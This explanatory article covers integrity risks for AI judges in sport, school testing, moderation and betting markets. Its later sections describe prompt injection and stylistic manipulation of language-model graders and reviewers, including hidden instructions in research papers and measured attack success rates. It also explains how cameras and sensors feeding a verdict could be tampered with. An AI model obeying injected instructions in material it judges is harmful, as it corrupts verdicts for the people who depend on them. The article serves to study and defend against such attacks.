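# Integrity safeguards for AI judges and referees in contested outcomes

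## AI systems as judges where someone profits from the result

An AI judge is an AI system whose output decides, or largely decides, a contested outcome, such as whether a tennis ball landed out, what mark an essay gets, whether a post stays online, or which side of a dispute must pay. Each outcome has interested parties, who gain or lose by the verdict, including contestants, bettors, platforms and the companies that sell the judging system. Integrity safeguards are the rules, technical controls and investigations that keep these parties from improperly influencing the verdict. Many come from sport, which dealt with bribed players and officials long before it used computers.

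### Accuracy and integrity: the Hoberg case

Pat Hoberg became a full-time Major League Baseball (MLB) umpire in 2017 and was known as one of the best at the umpire's central task, deciding whether a pitch that the batter lets pass is a ball or a strike. In Game 2 of the 2022 World Series, he called all 129 such pitches correctly, according to Front Office Sports. Fox Sports' *Umpire Pat Hoberg called perfect game in Astros' Game 2 win* (2022) attributes the count to Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires against the league's own pitch-tracking data. MLB dismissed Hoberg in May 2024 and upheld the dismissal on appeal in February 2025, for reasons unrelated to his calls.

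The league's account, *MLB's dismissal of umpire Pat Hoberg upheld following appeal* (2025), begins with a tip from a licensed betting company in February 2024. Hoberg had opened a betting account in his own name, using a device also linked to the account of someone who bet on baseball. That account belonged to a friend, a professional poker player, and Hoberg had used it for years to bet on other sports. League rules allow umpires to bet legally on other sports. The Durango Herald reported that the friend placed 141 bets on baseball between April 2021 and November 2023, worth almost $214,000, and won nearly $35,000 overall. Eight of those bets were on five games in which Hoberg umpired or handled replay reviews. None of the eight made money, their average size was normal for the friend, and investigators saw no pattern in the games suggesting that the bets influenced Hoberg's calls.

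Investigators also found no baseball bet by Hoberg, who denied knowing that his friend had bet on baseball. But both men deleted their messages after the league made contact. CBS Sports' *MLB fires umpire Pat Hoberg for violating gambling policy* quotes the league's statement, in which MLB concluded that Hoberg "could not be trusted" to maintain the integrity of the game. Commissioner Rob Manfred wrote that the conduct created "at minimum the appearance of impropriety".

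Hoberg called the perfect game during the period of his friend's betting, so he was accurate and compromised at the same time. A bookmaker's device records exposed the shared account, which pitch tracking could not have done. A high accuracy score would not rule out a sold call either, because an umpire who deliberately miscalled one pitch out of 129 would still score 99.2%, and one pitch may be all a bettor needs. The accuracy figure that a developer publishes for an AI judge has the same limitation. It measures average performance and does not show who can alter the system or what they have staked on it.

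### What counts as an AI judge

Whether a system counts as an AI judge depends on its effect on the outcome. Football's semi-automated offside technology counts. The computer determines whether an attacker's body was beyond the last defender when a teammate kicked the ball, and a human official then verifies the result, as the barrister Thomas Beardsworth described in a post for his London chambers, 2 Hare Court (2025). A system that only gave the referee a player's speed at the moment of a tackle would not count, because the referee would still make the decision. Umpire Scorecards does not count either, because its ratings appear after the game and change no call.

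Each AI judge has a developer, who trains the model; a vendor, who sells the judging system; and an operator, who runs it in a given contest. One company may fill more than one of these roles.

Many AI judges of written material are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and that their developers have then trained further to follow instructions. An operator gives the model the rules or marking scheme along with the essay, post or legal claim, and asks for a score or ruling with reasons. The model usually produces its answer with some randomness, so the same essay can get different marks on two runs. The model generates its written reasons by the same process, and they may not describe what affected the score. The model also receives the operator's rules and the contestant's text as one stream of words, so a sentence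 planted in an essay can work as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection.

### The four main uses

Sports officiating is the most visible use. At Wimbledon, electronic line calling uses video from more than 450 cameras across 18 courts to call "out" or "fault" immediately, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). Three of the four Grand Slam tournaments and every event on the men's ATP Tour now use electronic line calling, while the French Open chose to keep human line judges for 2026, according to a later RNZ report (2025). Players gain ranking points and prize money from the calls, and bettors gain from bets on single points as well as matches.

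Texas uses an automated model to score short and extended written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR, The Texas Tribune reported. Students who fail may have to take a remedial class or miss out on athletics. Their schools can have more to lose, because the Texas Education Agency rates every public school and district from A to F, based largely on test scores, and low ratings can lead to closure or state intervention, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). After the Arlington school district appealed writing scores it thought were too low, six of its campuses rose by a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The people who prepare students for the test, and in some cases supervise it, therefore have their own stake in the marks.

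Content adjudication means deciding whether a post, video, advertisement or account breaks a platform's rules. The judge receives the item, often with the surrounding conversation, the account's history and complaints from other users, and decides whether to leave the item up, label it, limit its reach or take it down. A shop whose listing disappears loses sales, and the rival who filed the complaint may pick them up. A political campaign gains if an opponent's video stays offline until after the vote. The platform, which writes the rules and runs the judge, also has a stake in the result. It earns advertising money from posts that hold people's attention, pays for each review and may face fines for leaving illegal material up.

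In dispute resolution, an AI system reads contracts, invoices, messages and arguments from each side, then rules on who owes what or drafts a ruling for a person to approve, as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does in construction cases. The two sides have opposed interests. The provider of the service may also have a stake in the result if one side is a company that sends it hundreds of disputes a year and the other is a customer who will appear only once. In prediction markets, people trade on whether an event will happen, and a ruling on what happened determines which side of each trade gets paid.

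### Measurement and judgment

Whether a ball was out is a question of measurement, and a better instrument would give a better answer because where the ball landed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Deciding whether an essay is good takes judgment, and the answer depends on a standard and the reader who applies it.

Measurements and judgments can be corrupted in different ways. To falsify a measurement, someone has to reach the equipment or its settings, such as a camera's aim, the stored position of a line or an off switch. Changing some words in the marking scheme, the model's training examples or the submission may be enough to skew a judgment. An operator can test a line-calling system against a second instrument or a ball at a known spot and state the error in millimetres, but an essay mark can only be compared with other marks. When the Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring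 in 2025, human markers raised 35% of the scores, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The district picked which tests to send, presumably ones that looked too low, and a human's higher mark is a second opinion on the essay, so the 35% is not the computer's error rate across all tests.

Measurements still depend on people's choices. In baseball's automated ball-strike challenge system, introduced in 2026, the strike zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of a player's measured height, and the system reads a pitch's location over the middle of home plate instead of the front, according to the league's statistics site, Baseball Savant. For a player 1.85 metres tall, moving either limit by one percentage point would shift that edge of the zone by almost two centimetres, so anyone able to change the limits could change calls without tampering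 with the cameras.

Organisers sometimes class a factual question as a matter of judgment. Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reported that for 2026 Wimbledon introduced video reviews, with no limit on requests, for what it calls the umpire's judgement calls, but gave players no way to challenge electronic line calls. The judgement calls include whether a ball bounced twice, which is a matter of fact that the line-calling system does not cover. In practice, whether a call can be challenged depends on whether the umpire or the machine made it.

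### Error, tampering and partiality

A measuring system can fail without anyone cheating. In July 2025, during a fourth-round Wimbledon match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and the British player Sonay Kartal, someone switched off the ball tracking on part of one side of Centre Court by mistake. The system missed three calls in one game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. The chair umpire, who did not know the system was off, called two of them himself. The third would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game, but he ordered a replay of the point and she lost the game, though she won the match. She still wondered aloud whether the umpire's decision had something to do with Kartal being local.

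If the operator had instead switched off the tracking on purpose, because a friend had money on Kartal, the missed calls would have been identical, but this would have been tampering. Tampering is deliberate interference with the evidence, the model, its instructions or its output to change a verdict. Only access logs, messages or betting records could have shown whether the operator acted deliberately. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* reported that the club removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand. This guards against both accidental and deliberate shutoffs.

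Partiality is a lean towards one party or group, and it can exist without anyone interfering in the case at hand. If a moderation model learned from reviewers who removed posts in one dialect more readily than others, it would do the same, and each removal would look like an ordinary mistake. Someone would have to compare many decisions to detect the lean. Investigators found no sign of tampering or partiality in Hoberg's calls, but MLB punished him for his closeness to someone with a stake in the games and for the deleted messages.

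### Match-fixing and spot-fixing

Match-fixing commonly means arranging the result of a contest in advance, usually to win bets on it, but the legal definition is wider. The Council of Europe's convention on the subject (2014) defines manipulation as an intentional act, omission or arrangement that aims to improperly alter "the result or the course" of a competition, so as to remove some or all of its unpredictability and gain an undue advantage. Honest errors and unplanned bias fall outside this definition because they are not intentional. The convention covers officials, including referees and jury members, and requires states to encourage sports bodies to ban them from betting on their own competitions. These duties apply to natural and legal persons, and software is neither, so any duty has to fall on the people and companies around it.

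The words "or the course" cover spot-fixing, which means arranging a single event within a contest. Dawn (2010) explained the term after British police arrested a man over three deliberate no-balls, or illegal deliveries, by Pakistani bowlers in a Test match at Lord's. A criminal court later found the allegation proved, as Blackshaw recounts in a law journal article on match-fixing. Part of a no-ball's appeal to a fixer is that it does the bowling side little harm, so the player can do what the bettor paid for and still try to win.

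Gamblers can profit from an event as small as a single pitch. In December 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Emmanuel Clase, a pitcher for the Cleveland Guardians, of conspiring with gamblers who bet on individual pitches, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). The case involved 20 pitches over three seasons, 18 of them by Clase. The jury convicted his teammate Luis Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy and acquitted him of three other charges. Prosecutors put the gamblers' winnings at $460,000 or more. These "prop" bets pay out on a detail of play, such as a pitch's speed or whether it is a ball or a strike, rather than on who wins. In the original charges, prosecutors alleged that Clase threw many of the pitches into the dirt to make sure the umpire would call them balls (U.S. Attorney's Office,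 Eastern District of New York, *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting*, 2025).

The pitching scheme relied on accurate umpiring. A flawless AI judge would have called the same pitches balls, and the gamblers would still have won their bets, so replacing the umpire does nothing about a corrupt contestant. A corrupt judge can spot-fix by slanting a single close decision, which is far harder to notice than fixing a whole match. Similarly, a corrupt grader could change the result of one essay on the border of a pass.

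### The path of a decision

A contested decision can pass through seven stages: evidence, model, verdict, approval, appeal, monitoring and sanction. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) describes a 2025 scoring failure in Massachusetts that involved most of them. The evidence was about 750,000 student essays from the state's MCAS tests, which the model scored using examples that humans had already marked. In sport, under the Council of Europe's convention, referees should be appointed "at the latest possible stage", which leaves fixers less time to reach them. This safeguard is hard to copy at the model stage because an operator has to choose and test a model well before the contest.

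In Massachusetts, an AI system scored student essays, out of seven in the case that came to light. Humans also marked 10% of the essays to look for discrepancies, and the state sent preliminary results to school districts before making them final. In mid-July, a teacher in Lowell thought that some scores did not fit the essays. A district official re-marked three of them. Two were off by one and two points, and the third had received a zero where the official gave it a six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, and the state's final count was roughly 1,400 wrongly scored essays, fewer than one in 500. If the 10% sample was random, about 140 of those essays should also have had a human mark, and the state has not explained why comparing the scores did not reveal the problem before the teacher noticed it.

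Monitoring means watching scores, bets and conduct across many decisions for signs of manipulation. Massachusetts did some monitoring after the complaint by having the score distributions of randomly chosen batches re-examined. It had no one to sanction because the cause was a technical fault. In Hoberg's case, nobody identified a corrupted call, and the process consisted almost entirely of the later stages: an alert from a betting company, an investigation, a dismissal and an unsuccessful appeal.

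## Tampering with sensors and data sources

An AI judge that applies the rules perfectly will still reach the wrong verdict if its evidence is false. In sport that evidence comes from cameras and sensors, and in some betting markets it comes from a single thermometer. Someone may have tampered with a thermometer at a Paris airport in April 2026, but investigators had published no conclusion by late August. Wimbledon said its line-calling failure in 2025 was an accident. The argument over the ball sensor at the 2026 World Cup was about what the data meant and how much of it FIFA, football's governing body, should disclose.

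### How cameras produce a line call or an offside call

Before a match, technicians calibrate each camera by working out exactly where it is, which way it points and how its lens bends the image. They film known points, such as the corners of the court, and adjust the figures until the software puts those points in the right place. Each pixel then corresponds to a line of sight from the camera. If a camera 50 metres from the play turns by a hundredth of a degree, because the sun warms its mount or somebody knocks it, its line of sight moves by almost nine millimetres at the ball. Someone with access to the settings could cause a similar error by changing the stored position of a line. Tennis players swap ends, so a false baseline would hurt both of them over a whole match, and a fixer who wanted to favour one player would have to move it only briefly, for a point or two.

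A single camera shows the ball's direction but not its distance, so the software finds the ball in images from several cameras and calculates where their lines of sight come closest to meeting. This is called triangulation, and its accuracy depends heavily on where the cameras are. For two cameras side by side, each pixel of error changes the calculated distance by roughly Z²/(f × B), where Z is the distance to the ball, B is the gap between the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose each camera is 50 metres away and its image, 3,840 pixels wide, covers 30 metres of the pitch, which makes f 6,400. One pixel of error then changes the calculated distance by about 8 centimetres if the cameras are 5 metres apart, but only about 2 centimetres if they are 20 metres apart. Blocking one well-placed camera could therefore make the calls less accurate without stopping the system.

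The software also has to choose an instant, which in tennis is the bounce. The bounce usually falls between two frames. At 100 frames a second, a ball travelling at 30 metres a second moves 30 centimetres from one frame to the next. The software therefore fits curves to the ball's path before and after the bounce and calculates where they meet the ground.

In football, offside is judged at the moment a teammate touches the ball. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second leaves 20 milliseconds between them, and a player running at 8 metres a second covers 16 centimetres in that time. Picking the frame nearest the touch limits the error to 8 centimetres. If a defender is running the other way at the same speed, the limit doubles to 16 centimetres, because the gap between the two players changes twice as fast. A late frame usually shows an attacker too far forward and can make a legal position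 look offside, while an early frame can hide a real offside.

A sensor inside the ball narrows the uncertainty about when the ball was kicked. If it takes 500 readings a second, a player running at 8 metres a second covers only 1.6 centimetres between readings. But if the clocks in the ball and the cameras differ by 20 milliseconds, the player's measured position will be off by 16 centimetres, however often the sensor takes a reading. Anyone able to alter that offset could shift close offside calls without going near a camera or a ball. No documented case of this attack has come to light.

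Next the software builds a model of the ball or the players. A tennis ball is in if it touches any part of the line, and the ball flattens as it bounces, so the software must estimate its footprint as well as its centre. For offside, the software locates points such as shoulders, knees and toes, then builds a three-dimensional figure around them. When one player hides another, it must estimate the positions of the points the cameras cannot see. Arms do not count for offside, so a decision about a leaning attacker may depend on where the software places the boundary between arm and shoulder.

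The last step is to apply the offside rule, under which an attacker in the opponents' half is in an offside position if any part of the head, body or feet is nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. The picture shown to spectators looks exact, but it includes the errors from every earlier step. If independent errors were 2 centimetres for the attacker, 2 for the defender and 3 for the timing, the combined error would be √(2² + 2² + 3²), or about 4 centimetres. A player shown 3 centimetres offside might well have been onside. Organisers can allow a tolerance, but people will then dispute decisions near its limit.

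### The ball sensor at the 2026 World Cup

The offside system at the 2026 World Cup combined 16 tracking cameras with a sensor in the ball and could determine an offside position within 0.2 seconds, according to the Chinese science journalist 赵 (2026) in *看得更清楚的AI，为何没能终结世界杯判罚的争议？*. The article reports an accuracy of 98.7% without identifying who measured it or what counted as a correct decision. At that rate, 13 in every 1,000 decisions would be wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions were easy and the system got them all right, its accuracy on the 100 close ones would be 87%. To judge a narrow call, a team would also need the system's error in centimetres, which the percentage does not provide.

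The biggest dispute over the sensor came in the round of 32, when Joško Gvardiol scored for Croatia in the 103rd minute, apparently making it 2-2 against Portugal. Video officials then found an offside earlier in the move. The sensor had registered a touch by the Croatian forward Igor Matanović that was too slight to see with the naked eye or on video replays, as Robson reported in *What to know about new rules and technology* (2026). His teammate Mario Pašalić was in an offside position at that moment. According to Fejzović (2026), in *FIFA objasnila spornu odluku*, there would have been no offside if the Portuguese defender Renato Veiga had been the last to touch the ball before it reached Pašalić.

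So the sensor had to establish that a touch happened, as well as when. It measures the ball's acceleration and movement in three dimensions, and the video room combines its data with player positions from the stadium cameras, according to B.T.'s *Chip i bolden hjalp VAR med at annullere kroatisk udligning* (2026), which cites FIFA's website. A jolt does not identify who caused it, so officials have to work that out from where the players were, and here two opponents could have touched the ball.

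Robson reported FIFA's statement that the sensors could determine "any slight contact". That statement is about sensitivity, or how rarely the sensor misses a real touch. Croatia's case depends on how often the sensor or its software reports a touch when there was none. Making a detector more sensitive can make these false reports more common, because small vibrations from spin or an earlier kick may register as contact.

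Croatian journalists raised a different objection. They pointed to a line in FIFA's rules for the technology under which hair counts as part of the body only "if it affects the movement or trajectory of the ball", according to Ghanaian Times' *Croatians complain about 'Snicko' tech World Cup balls* (2026). The sensor does not settle whether a contact meets this condition, because any contact it registers has moved the ball in some way, if only by making the surface tremble, and the quoted line does not say how large the effect must be.

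Bug.hr's *Pametna lopta "izbacila" Hrvatsku sa Svjetskog prvenstva* reported that FIFA published an explanation and a chart of the sensor data that same night, but the public remained unconvinced. To check that the spike in the chart was Matanović's touch, an outsider would also need the raw readings, the threshold for calling something a touch, the clock records and examples of what the sensor registers when nobody touches the ball. According to 赵, Croatia wrote to FIFA asking for a detailed explanation and argued that FIFA should do more on the standards and methods for using such technology.

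Some fans suspected that FIFA wanted stars such as Portugal's Cristiano Ronaldo to stay in the tournament. In a Washington Post column, which Skai.gr published in Greek as *Η τεχνολογία υποτίθεται ότι θα έκανε το ποδόσφαιρο πιο δίκαιο* (2026), former world chess champion Garry Kasparov complained that nobody could disprove such suspicions. There is no public evidence that anyone altered the ball data, but FIFA ran the competition, held the data and chose what to release, so its own chart was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted it.

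### Missing data at Wimbledon

During Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's match against Sonay Kartal at Wimbledon in 2025, someone switched off part of the ball tracking, so the evidence for a disputed point was missing. The club first said that the system had been off for only that point. It corrected this later that day after further investigation, the BBC reported. The club told Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the tracking had been off "on part of the server's side of the court for one game".

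An automated line-calling system calls "out" when a ball lands out and stays silent when it lands in. It is also silent when it is off, so players and the umpire could easily mistake a missing measurement for a good ball. A status light on the umpire's chair would remove that ambiguity, as would a short sound after every measured bounce, though players might not tolerate the sound.

The club said afterwards that it still had "full confidence" in the accuracy of the tracking. That may be fair, since the tracking had measured nothing wrongly, but the failure was not one of accuracy. An average of at least 25 cameras per court protects against a failed lens or a blocked view, but not against one operator turning off the tracking that all of those cameras feed. Until 2024, line judges made the calls and players could ask for an electronic review, as the Lethbridge Herald noted, so a failure of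 the electronics still left a human call in place. The club lost this second source when it dropped the line judges.

Two days after Pavlyuchenkova's match, the system made the opposite mistake. During Karen Khachanov's quarter-final against Taylor Fritz, it announced "fault" on a shot that had landed in, and the players had to replay the point, RNZ reported. This time the umpire knew about the error, because everybody heard the call.

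### The Paris temperature market

Polymarket, a prediction market, settled its bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using the French weather service's automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that readings there suddenly rose by 4C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's recorded high. On 15 April, the air had begun to cool when the reading went from 16.9C to 21.9C in 12 minutes.

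NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would go above about 18C, and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply that the market gave the bet about a one in 180 chance. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was 20 times the trader's usual one and that no other station in the area had recorded the temperature spike. The trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

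The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume. The high volume is weaker evidence than the single bet, because a strange reading also attracts traders after it appears.

The meteorologist Ruben Hallali told Insurance Journal that humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9C to 21.9C cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter if the amount of vapour stays the same. The fall suggests that warm air surrounded the instruments, which fits a nearby heat source better than a broken thermometer or an edited temperature record. A heat burst, a rare gust of hot, dry air from a weakening thunderstorm, can have the same effect, but neighbouring stations would often record it too. The readings alone cannot rule out an innocent source of heat beside the sensor, such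 as a running engine, but two such accidents within ten days, one of them coinciding with an unusually large bet at long odds, would be unlikely.

Météo-France, the weather service, inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for interference with an automated data system. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reports that the service cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" and its analysis of the data. Météo-France has not said publicly what it found. The hairdryer became the best-known part of the story, but NPR traced that theory, and a rival one involving a cigarette lighter, to online forums. The headline of Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the hairdryer claim to the weather service, but the article's account of the complaint mentions only physical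 findings and sensor analysis.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's cybercrime police, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The regulator wrote in July that sensors "may have been hacked". It also noted that Polymarket did not check the identity of its French and European users, which makes it harder to connect a bet with a person near a runway. Météo-France told Claims Journal (2026) that the investigation was still ongoing at the end of August. Tampering is therefore a well-supported suspicion, but neither the method nor a culprit is public.

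A better judge would not have prevented the payout, because a language model asked to settle the bet from the station's record would also have read 21.9C and paid the same traders. Engadget found no indication that Polymarket made anyone return their winnings. On 19 April Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport, so the bets still depended on a single thermometer.

### Defences and their costs

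The most direct remedy for Paris is to use several stations and take the median reading. If three stations report 17C, 17C and 21.9C, the one corrupted sensor raises the average by more than a degree and a half, to 18.6C. The median stays at 17C, and an attacker would have to corrupt two stations to raise it that much. One corrupted sensor can still change the outcome when the temperature is close to the contract's threshold. Suppose a contract pays if the temperature exceeds 18C, and the honest readings are 17.8C, 17.9C and 18.1C. The median is 17.9C, but heating the coolest sensor to 22C raises it to 18.1C, and the contract pays. Using a median also means the contract no longer depends on the temperature at a single station, which matters to a business that bought it to insure against the weather at one particular place.

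Kalshi, another prediction market, announced a version of this defence in August 2026. Its partner, The Weather Company, compares readings with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values before Kalshi settles its contracts, according to Claims Journal. That should catch a 5C jump at one station, but is much less likely to catch a half-degree change, which can change the outcome when the temperature is close to a threshold. The Weather Company also draws on more than 400,000 personal weather stations, and some of their owners may be betting. Real readings can occasionally look implausible too, so the screen needs a published rule for rejecting them. Without one, the people who run it will in effect choose the winners, and they work for The Weather Company, which also plans to show Kalshi's odds on its website and app.

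Extra data sources help only to the extent that they can fail independently. Twenty-five cameras that share a clock, a calibration file and an operator give little protection against a fault in any of those. In tennis, an independent check would be a second system from another company or a line judge, and either costs money at every court to check a few calls a year. Broadcast footage is cheaper and often good enough for a ball that lands well out, but not for one that misses by two millimetres.

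Calibration records protect against drift and altered settings. Before and after play, someone other than the operator can place a ball at surveyed spots, compare the system's positions with the true ones, and sign the result. This takes time, and it misses any change made after the first check and reversed before the second. With fixed markers in view of the cameras, the software can repeat part of the check continuously. Organisers prefer to publish a percentage, possibly because publishing the measured error would also show players how reliable a three-centimetre offside call is.

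Locks, seals and fences keep people away from equipment, and a broken seal shows that somebody has opened it. A fence or security camera will protect a thermometer better than a seal, because a thermometer needs contact with the outside air and a person can warm it without opening anything. Sealing equipment also slows down legitimate repairs. Wimbledon's removal of the manual off switch has a similar drawback, because operators now have one less way to silence a system that starts making false calls.

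Access logs record who changed a setting or switched something off, and when. The operator should not be able to edit them, so each entry has to be copied to someone else as it is made. At Wimbledon, an automatic alert from the log could have notified the umpire during the game that the system had been shut down. Logs do not record why somebody pressed a button, and they contain no trace of a person warming a thermometer from outside. Sealing the software does not prevent this either, since it protects only the model.

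Organisers also need to set a rule for missing data before anyone knows whom it will favour. Replaying a point disadvantages the player who had won it. Suppose a player who wins 60% of points wins the point that should give her the game, but a fault forces a replay. If she loses the replay, the score goes to deuce, where a player has to go two points ahead to win. Her chance of winning from deuce is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, so a fault that was not hers has cut her chance of winning the game from 100% to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.69, or about 88%. Using video first, and replaying only when the video is unclear, would have spared Pavlyuchenkova this disadvantage, since the ball was clearly out.

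In a betting market, cancelling every bet when a sensor fails gives anyone who is about to lose a reason to break the sensor. Settling bets on the last good reading gives traders a reason to cut the feed when that reading favors them. Delaying payment until the weather service has checked its data avoids some of these problems, but it gives traders a reason to tamper with the service's corrections and doesn't settle who decides a dispute. In Paris, a delay would probably have exposed both spikes before anyone collected, but it would also have tied up honest traders' money while technicians inspected the thermometer.

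## Submissions written to manipulate a language-model judge

An essay, research paper or legal pleading is evidence written by an interested party. That party can tamper with the judgment by including text that influences the model without informing it. In prompt injection, the text gives the model instructions. Other text only argues or impresses, but it can still change a verdict when the facts stay the same.

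### Why a model follows text it should only assess

The operator's rules and the contestant's essay reach the model as one stream of words, so operators usually put markers around the essay to show where it begins and ends. But the markers are part of the same stream. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything between the markers, but this training can fail on wording unlike the training examples. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and user data separately, so that data cannot run as a command, but language models in common use have no equivalent barrier.

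*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) examined a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as it marked student answers. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it produces the next word. An injected instruction drew more attention than the marking scheme, which received less than it had without the injection. But attention is only a rough guide to what determines a mark. When the researchers added warnings against injected text, the warning that drew the most attention was not the most effective.

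A submission can also manipulate a judge through its style. Models learn to judge partly from human preferences, and people often prefer longer, more polished answers, which often are better. A model that learns this association will also reward polish when the polished answer is wrong. Subramanian (2026) found in *To Jev or Not to Jev* that GPT-5.6, used without extended reasoning, lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The study also tested 14 decision models, cheaper systems that return only a probability, an option or a score, and all but one lost between 15 and 33 points. Some models also favour text they wrote.

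Language models resist some kinds of persuasion. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models legal cases from earlier experiments on human judges, and sympathy for a party, which had influenced the humans, did not sway the models. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models argued cases before other models acting as judges. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the judges were less persuadable when the advocates worked from the arguments in the original case, which suggests that legal content mattered as well as presentation. But a fair coin would give 14 or more heads in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence.

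An operator cannot prevent manipulation by screening out emotional language. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 persuasion techniques on models that judge answers about images. The amount of rhetoric in an explanation had almost no correlation with how much it misled the models.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv contained instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorts them into four types, from brief demands for a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper. The true number was probably higher, because Lin searched for known phrases, which would miss other wording, and because an author could include an instruction during review and remove it before posting the paper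 publicly.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the journal Nature in which more than half of researchers said they used AI in peer review, often against the rules. It also reports that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026. The *Peer-review Ethics* rules of a second conference, ICML, forbid any attempt at prompt injection. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* lists prompt injection among the abuses covered by "cascading desk rejections", which are rejections without review that can extend beyond the offending paper.

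ICML itself also hid instructions in every submitted paper, to detect reviews written by language models. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had used language models after agreeing not to. The total does not measure how many authors tried to manipulate a review. A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* called the technique a "poor mechanism", while Shah, who led the effort, called it "viable and feasible". It works only when the reviewer's model follows the hidden text, so it will catch fewer people as models become more resistant to such instructions.

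### How often manipulation works

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 judge models, using a framework called RobustJudge that covers eight tasks, including translation, coding and mathematics, with 20 to 30 examples of each. A judge scored an honest answer, then the same answer with an attack applied. On translation, an attack that combined several techniques succeeded every time against three of five models and at least 90% of the time against the other two.

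These figures overstate what an attacker would gain. An attack counted as successful if the score rose by more than the answer's measured quality did, so it counted even when the added text made a translation worse and the judge left its score unchanged. Manipulation was harder when the judge compared answers. Against one model, Openchat-3.5, the combined attack succeeded 100% of the time when the judge scored a single answer, but only 28% of the time when it chose between that answer and a good reference answer.

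Most of the models were small, and all are now old. But attacks on GPT-4o, then a common choice for judging, still succeeded 71% of the time on average. Alibaba's commercial judging service resisted the standard attacks, but combining two methods changed its scores.

A judge's resistance to manipulation can depend heavily on its prompt template, the fixed text that sets out its role, the criteria and the format of its answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites RobustJudge's finding that the choice of template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, three attacks succeeded 1% of the time on average under one standard template and 43% under another. The template that protected Llama best was the worst of the three templates for Mistral-7B, with an average attack success rate of 62%.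 An operator therefore has to test the template and the model together, and test them again after changing either.

Tests from 2026 show that newer models have improved but can still be manipulated. Li, Filippov and colleagues had five models mark 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions, with and without an attack. Although the attacker had to use the same text for every question and could not see the marking scheme, the mark rose in 56.9% of attempts on average. Two of the three classes of attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was more vulnerable to the third, which contains no explicit command. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one added sentence raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the grader had no protection, with gains ranging from 2 to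 16 points.

Li, Xiong and colleagues gave 898 machine-learning papers to 12 models, with and without a hidden instruction. Among papers that a model had first rated below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised the score of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash but only 9.5% with GPT-5.4. The newest large models did better still in Subramanian's November 2026 test, in which the wrong answer in each pair carried a note to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 2.3% of the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5's. Among the decision models, the figure ranged from 0% to 49%. These results suggest that an operator who picks a cheap judge for a large volume of cases may be giving up a protection that the best models now have, although the test used only simple notes and does not show how these judges would fare against someone who kept trying.

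### Separating evidence from instructions

The most direct defence is to help the model tell a submission from the operator's instructions. Software can do this by marking the untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' tests. An attacker who knows the marking scheme can imitate it, so generating a new one for each submission is safer.

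RobustJudge reported much less encouraging results. Putting markers around the answer, adding a warning and repeating the task after the answer each left average attack success at 61% to 63%, about the same as for Openchat-3.5 with no defence. Retokenisation, which splits words into different pieces from those the model normally receives, reduced the average to 17%. But it can also make the judge misread honest answers, and the combined attack still succeeded every time.

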